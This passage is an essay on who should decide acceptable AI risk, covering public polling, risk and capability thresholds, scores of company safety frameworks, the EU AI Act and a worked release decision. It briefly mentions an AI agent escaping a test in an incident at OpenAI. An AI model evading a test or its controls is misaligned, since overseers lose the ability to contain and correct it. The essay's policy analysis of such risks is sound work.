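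The demand for outside control of AI companies is more useful, and it is the best-supported judgement. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In October, two-thirds of respondents to an ABC poll said it wasn't doing enough, including 80% of Democrats, 66% of independents and 54% of Republicans. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) had already found that 68% favoured regulation for public safety. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and CBS found that people tend to doubt the companies can manage AI responsibly on their own.

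People don't need to understand AI very well to think that companies should not be the only judges of their own safety. They have seen other industries test their own products, and they can recognise a conflict of interest. They should listen if experts tell them that a particular regulator would be incompetent or that a particular rule would do more harm than good. But it is hard to think of a technical fact about AI that would justify leaving safety judgments to the companies alone.

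The wish for slower development is nearly as consistent, but it depends more on beliefs that may be wrong. Many people who want a slowdown in the United States might change their minds if it let a more reckless developer take the lead. An analyst can tell a government that the public would support slower development, but should add that nobody has measured how much slower people want it to be, or what they would give up for it.

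People also consistently worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. The Quinnipiac poll found a split of 52% to 33%, CBS found the same order, and voters in Gruetzemacher's study gave particular weight to misuse. This ranking would be a poor basis for dividing a safety budget, because it depends heavily on how likely people think each danger is. A person may rank misuse higher mainly because she has encountered fraudsters but never an AI agent that escaped a test. More incidents like the one at OpenAI could reverse her ranking without changing her values.

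The public's probability estimates are the least usable of all. An analyst shouldn't use 15% in a cost-benefit analysis just because it was the median survey answer, and she shouldn't treat the 73% who are concerned about human survival as having rejected any particular level of risk. A government can fairly cite public opinion when it requires AI companies to pass independent safety tests, but not yet when it decides how strict those tests should be.

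## Who should say how much AI risk is acceptable?

A government that requires AI companies to pass safety tests must decide how strict those tests should be, and it can't yet get the answer from opinion polls. The most direct approach is to set a risk threshold, a level of risk above which an activity must stop or add safeguards. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

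*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how companies that build the most capable AI systems could use risk thresholds. A threshold sets the highest acceptable chance of a particular harm. Before releasing a system or starting a large training run, a company would estimate the chance of that harm and compare it with the threshold. If the estimate was too high, the company would add safeguards and estimate again.

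Many industries use two thresholds to judge risk. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A plant whose risk falls between the two may operate, but its owner has to keep making it safer until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

A company can also use a risk threshold to work out which capabilities to test for. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a 1-in-10,000 chance a year that a system helps somebody kill 1,000 people with a biological weapon. Analysts think there is a 1-in-500 chance each year that a group will attempt this with the system's help. If the system can advise on only a few steps, the group has a 1-in-50 chance of succeeding, which makes the yearly risk 1 in 25,000, within the regulator's limit. If it can coach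 them through the whole project, they have a 1-in-10 chance, which makes the yearly risk 1 in 5,000, above the limit. The company would therefore test whether the system can coach a group through the whole project.

Some help: 1/500 × 1/50 = 1 in 25,000

Full coaching: 1/500 × 1/10 = 1 in 5,000

Only the weaker system is within the limit, so the company needs more safeguards before its systems can coach people through the whole project. A level of ability that triggers such safeguards is called a capability threshold.

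Koessler and her co-authors recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because it is easier to test what a system can do than to estimate how likely it is to cause a disaster. There have been few incidents to learn from, and a company that wants to release a system has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and her co-authors still want companies to write down risk thresholds first. Otherwise a company with an expensive system ready for release can decide that whatever risk the system poses is acceptable.

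### Three ways to choose the number

Koessler and colleagues found three main ways in which regulators have set acceptable levels of risk. One is to use revealed preferences, meaning the risks people take in everyday activities such as driving. This has the same weakness as Starr's attempt to infer the public's wishes from accident records, since people may put up with a risk they don't find acceptable. It also transfers badly to AI, because nobody can opt out of a catastrophe that kills everyone, whereas people who dislike the risk of driving can take the train.

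Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. This has produced a fair amount of agreement on the acceptable risk of a single person's death, which many regulators set at 1 in a million a year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, however, the acceptable likelihood ranges from 1 in a million a year under British limits on transporting dangerous substances to 1 in 100 billion a year under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. The Swiss authority calls even 1 in a billion unacceptable, which is a thousandth of the likelihood the British limits accept.

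A regulator who wants to follow precedent therefore has to decide whether AI is more like a chemical lorry or a Swiss tunnel. She also has to stretch a limit for 1,000 deaths to cover 8 billion. If she kept the expected number of deaths the same, the British figure would give

1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.001 expected deaths a year

0.001 ÷ 8 billion ≈ 1 in 8 trillion a year.

The Swiss figure would give 1 in 800 quadrillion. Nobody could show that an AI system met either limit.

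Precedent does offer guidance on larger risks, though. A 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year. The British limits make even 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable for an accident that kills only 1,000 people, so every limit in the range would rule out the AI system. But regulators set those limits for industries whose benefits they knew. Switzerland wouldn't accept such a risk from a tunnel, but that doesn't settle whether it should accept it from AI that could cure most cancers.

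The remaining method, cost-benefit analysis, tries to account for benefits. Few regulators have used it systematically to set a threshold, but maritime regulators have. They used companies' revenue to measure how much benefit aviation produces per death, then applied the same ratio to ships. They chose aviation because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record.

Suppose the acceptable ratio were one expected death per $2 billion of revenue. An AI company with revenue of $50 billion could then impose 25 expected deaths a year, whereas a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing everyone amounts to 8 million expected deaths a year. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would leave out many of AI's benefits, such as scientific discoveries. A broader analysis could allow far more risk, as Jones found when he assumed that AI would help people live longer. How much risk is acceptable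 therefore depends heavily on what the analyst counts as a benefit and how large she expects it to be.

So someone still has to make the value judgement, whichever method they use. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate people to make it, but encourage companies to start experimenting with thresholds straight away. They note that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a system.

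### What the companies have written down

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to say at what point they would consider a severe risk intolerable. Twelve have since published safety frameworks, policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management.

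Researchers scored AI companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One scored most of the criteria, another scored those about governance, and two more reviewed all the results. The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

One criterion was whether a company consults the public, or seeks guidance from regulators, about how much risk to accept. Eleven of the twelve companies scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% for saying that it draws on relevant research and on information shared through industry forums. Neither is public consultation, so on this evidence none of the companies has committed to asking the public.

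The frameworks also tend to give only half of a risk threshold, which needs both an amount of harm and a probability. None of the twelve puts numbers on both. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't say what chance of this it would accept. xAI mentions more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from misuse, again without a probability. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a company would go ahead if the chance of such harm were 1 in 100, or only if it were 1 in a million.

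Some companies also judge their risks relative to those of their competitors. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival had built an equally dangerous system without them, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It also promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The reasoning for lowering safeguards is sound for one company at a time, but if every company adopts it, each can cite the others to justify weaker safeguards, and the total risk may reach a level that none would have accepted alone.

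Stelling and colleagues scored documents, not behaviour, so a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests. They describe their criteria as aspirational, because AI companies have had much less time to develop these practices than nuclear operators have. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. These limitations do little to weaken the finding about consultation, because G42 also scored 0% on it and an undisclosed consultation would hardly count as public.

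xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the evaluation, mostly by making them vaguer. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, but later referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In February 2026, after the scoring had ended, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. It published a long explanation, so outsiders can at least argue with its reasons, but they had no say in the change. Under a Californian law, large AI companies can now be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, but they still choose how much risk to accept.

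### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help the police, to have safeguards good enough that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". That wording doesn't specify who makes the judgement. It will usually be the company that provides the system, because most providers will certify their own products. National authorities can investigate later and order a system off the market.

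The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act seemed to avoid the question by telling providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes what happened when the Commission applied this phrase strictly to medical devices and ruled out any consideration of cost. The bodies that certify devices said they were unsure when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost calculations in a separate document. Manufacturers still had to decide how much safety was enough, but the strict reading gave them a reason to hide how they decided.

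The European Parliament wanted providers to make a reasonable judgement and to involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant. The final law requires providers to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible. It mentions outside stakeholders only in its preamble, which isn't binding.

The law also relies on technical standards, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that the organisations that write them are the right bodies to weigh safety against other goods. Their members come mostly from the technology industry and have little experience of human rights. If they look to good industry practice, a company's commercial decision could shape the legal standard. In January 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Google would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take with AI because it feared losing ground to OpenAI. That fear was not evidence that Google had been too cautious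 before, though it may have been.

Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, had a similar worry about the draft. Somebody has to decide what counts as a harm to dignity or fairness, how to measure it, how to add different harms together and how much of the total to accept. They feared that these decisions would lack democratic legitimacy because the draft spread them among several public and private bodies. The Commission itself had written in 2000 that judging an acceptable level of risk for society is "an eminently political responsibility".

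Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models that could cause harm on a very large scale. Providers must have safeguards proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice published in July 2025 and sending its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Under the code, the company sets out and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and goes ahead with a model only if it finds that the model meets them. The code doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

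The company thus makes the first judgement, and the AI Office can see its criteria and object to them. This is better than leaving the judgement to companies alone, but the AI Office has no agreed public limit to compare the criteria with. If a company wrote that it would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, officials would have to decide whether that was too high. Fraser and Bello y Villarino propose that regulators issue guidance on such questions after hearing from the people affected.

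### Advice from builders and critics

Scientists and company executives already advise the public on how much AI risk to take. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and strong public support for building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI.

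The condition about scientific consensus is mostly about facts, although scientists who agreed that the chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000 could still disagree about whether to call that safe. The condition about public support leaves the choice of ends to the public, but the signatories also take the position that development should not go ahead until the public supports it. A society could instead allow development until a majority objects. The choice of default matters a great deal while most people have no settled view. Refusing by default is easier to defend when a risk is irreversible and nobody can avoid it, but it also makes people who would have benefited from the technology wait for a consensus that may never come.

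It is also unclear what would count as strong public support. Sixty per cent of Americans might be in favour while most of the world was against. Shulman and Thornley wanted longtermists to persuade citizens first and then ask the government for whatever citizens would pay for. The signatories reverse this order. The ban would start before anyone had measured public support for it and end only once the public wanted to lift it.

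In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators in without waiting for other companies.

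Amodei's conclusion that society must slow down depends partly on whether self-improvement has started, which is a factual question, and partly on which risks are worth taking. Someone could agree with him about the facts and still want faster progress for the sake of new medicines. His readers can judge which risks are worth taking as well as he can.

Amodei's role at Anthropic matters mainly for judging the factual claim. He can see what Anthropic's unreleased systems do, which most of his readers can't. But he runs a company that sells AI. An agreement on the pace of AI development might protect a leading company from competitors, and warnings about a product's power can also advertise it. Yet a slowdown could cost Anthropic a lot of money, and people are usually more credible when they speak against their own interests. Critics outside the companies have interests too, since campaign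 groups need donations and a scientist who has spent years warning of disaster has a reputation to protect.

Readers can't tell by guessing at motives whether AI systems are doing much of the work of building their successors. Outside evaluators could report on this, which is a good reason to want them, but their findings wouldn't show how fast society should develop AI.

About seven months before the essay, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause on its own. Dropping that promise is compatible with calling for coordination, because a company may believe that pausing alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. Both decisions would also suit a company that didn't want to stop. Anthropic's motives don't affect whether Amodei's argument for coordination is sound.

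### One system, four roles

Suppose a company asks a government for permission to release a powerful AI system. One team of experts puts the chance that it will kill everyone at 1%, and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. Both agree that the system would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and that another year of safety work would cut the risk by a tenth. The year's work would then save, in expectation,

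1% × 8 billion × 1/10 = 8 million lives

if the first team is right, and

0.01% × 8 billion × 1/10 = 80,000 lives

if the second team is. Waiting would cost a million lives. If only the expected deaths of people alive today matter, the government should therefore wait if it puts the risk above 1 in 800 and release the system if it puts it lower.

Irreversibility is also a reason to wait when the risk is somewhat lower, because a government that waits unnecessarily can still release the system next year, while releasing it too early may leave no second chance. This argument is stronger if the extra year would show which team is right, and weaker if a rival is about to release a similar system, since waiting would then reduce the risk much less. Waiting also has irreversible effects, since some patients will die in the meantime.

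Consent doesn't give a simple answer either. The system would endanger 8 billion people, and hardly any of them have agreed to it. If the government needed everyone's consent, one person could block any technology. If it held a national vote, its citizens would be accepting the risk on behalf of the rest of the world. The patients haven't agreed to wait, but their diseases already exist, whereas the company would be creating a new danger for everybody. Many people think creating a danger requires more justification than failing to remove one.

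An analyst who only records preferences would ask citizens for the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for the medicine. Suppose the median answer is 1 in 1,000. She would tell the government that the system is too dangerous for the typical citizen if the first team is right, but not if the second team is. People may have chosen 1 in 1,000 only because it was in the middle of the survey's list of options. Even if the figure is accurate, up to half of the respondents wanted a stricter limit. Other researchers can challenge her result by repeating the survey with a different list. Respondents will find it harder to challenge, since they may never learn how she used their answers, and foreigners can't correct a survey that left them out.

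**Clarifying.** An analyst can instead help a group of citizens to work out what they think. If someone says that she would accept a 1% risk, the analyst might ask whether she means 1% for this system or for all AI systems together. If companies released 20 systems, each with a separate 1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

The citizen may well lower her limit after seeing this. But the analyst could also have said that a 20-year delay would lead to 20 million deaths, which might have led her to raise her limit. An analyst who mentions only one of these facts can steer the group without saying anything false. Participants can object if they notice, and if they don't, a second group run by people with the opposite sympathies might reveal the problem.

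An analyst who takes the advisory view would give the government her own opinion as well. She might say, "You should refuse for a year. If the first team is right, you can't undo the mistake, and most of the people you would be endangering have no vote here." A colleague might advise the opposite, because a million deaths are certain and the catastrophe is not. Either could be wrong about what matters most, and officials might give either opinion the same authority as a technical estimate. An analyst who also belongs to one of the two teams may be tempted to adjust her estimate to support her advice. Anyone can contest her reasons, including the company, the patients and foreign governments, but they need to hear those reasons before the release. Private advice to a minister would give them little chance to do so.

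The analyst who decides announces whether the government permits the release. Where no law requires permission, the company's own staff already make this decision. They may know more about the system than anyone else, but the company would receive much of the profit and bear only a tiny part of the harm. A public official wouldn't have that incentive, though she could still impose an eccentric view of acceptable risk on everyone. A court might overrule her if the law gave it grounds, and legislators could take away her power, but both usually take months, while a company can release a system in an afternoon. An elected minister could make the same mistake, but she would have a mandate to decide, and voters who survived a bad decision could remove her for it.
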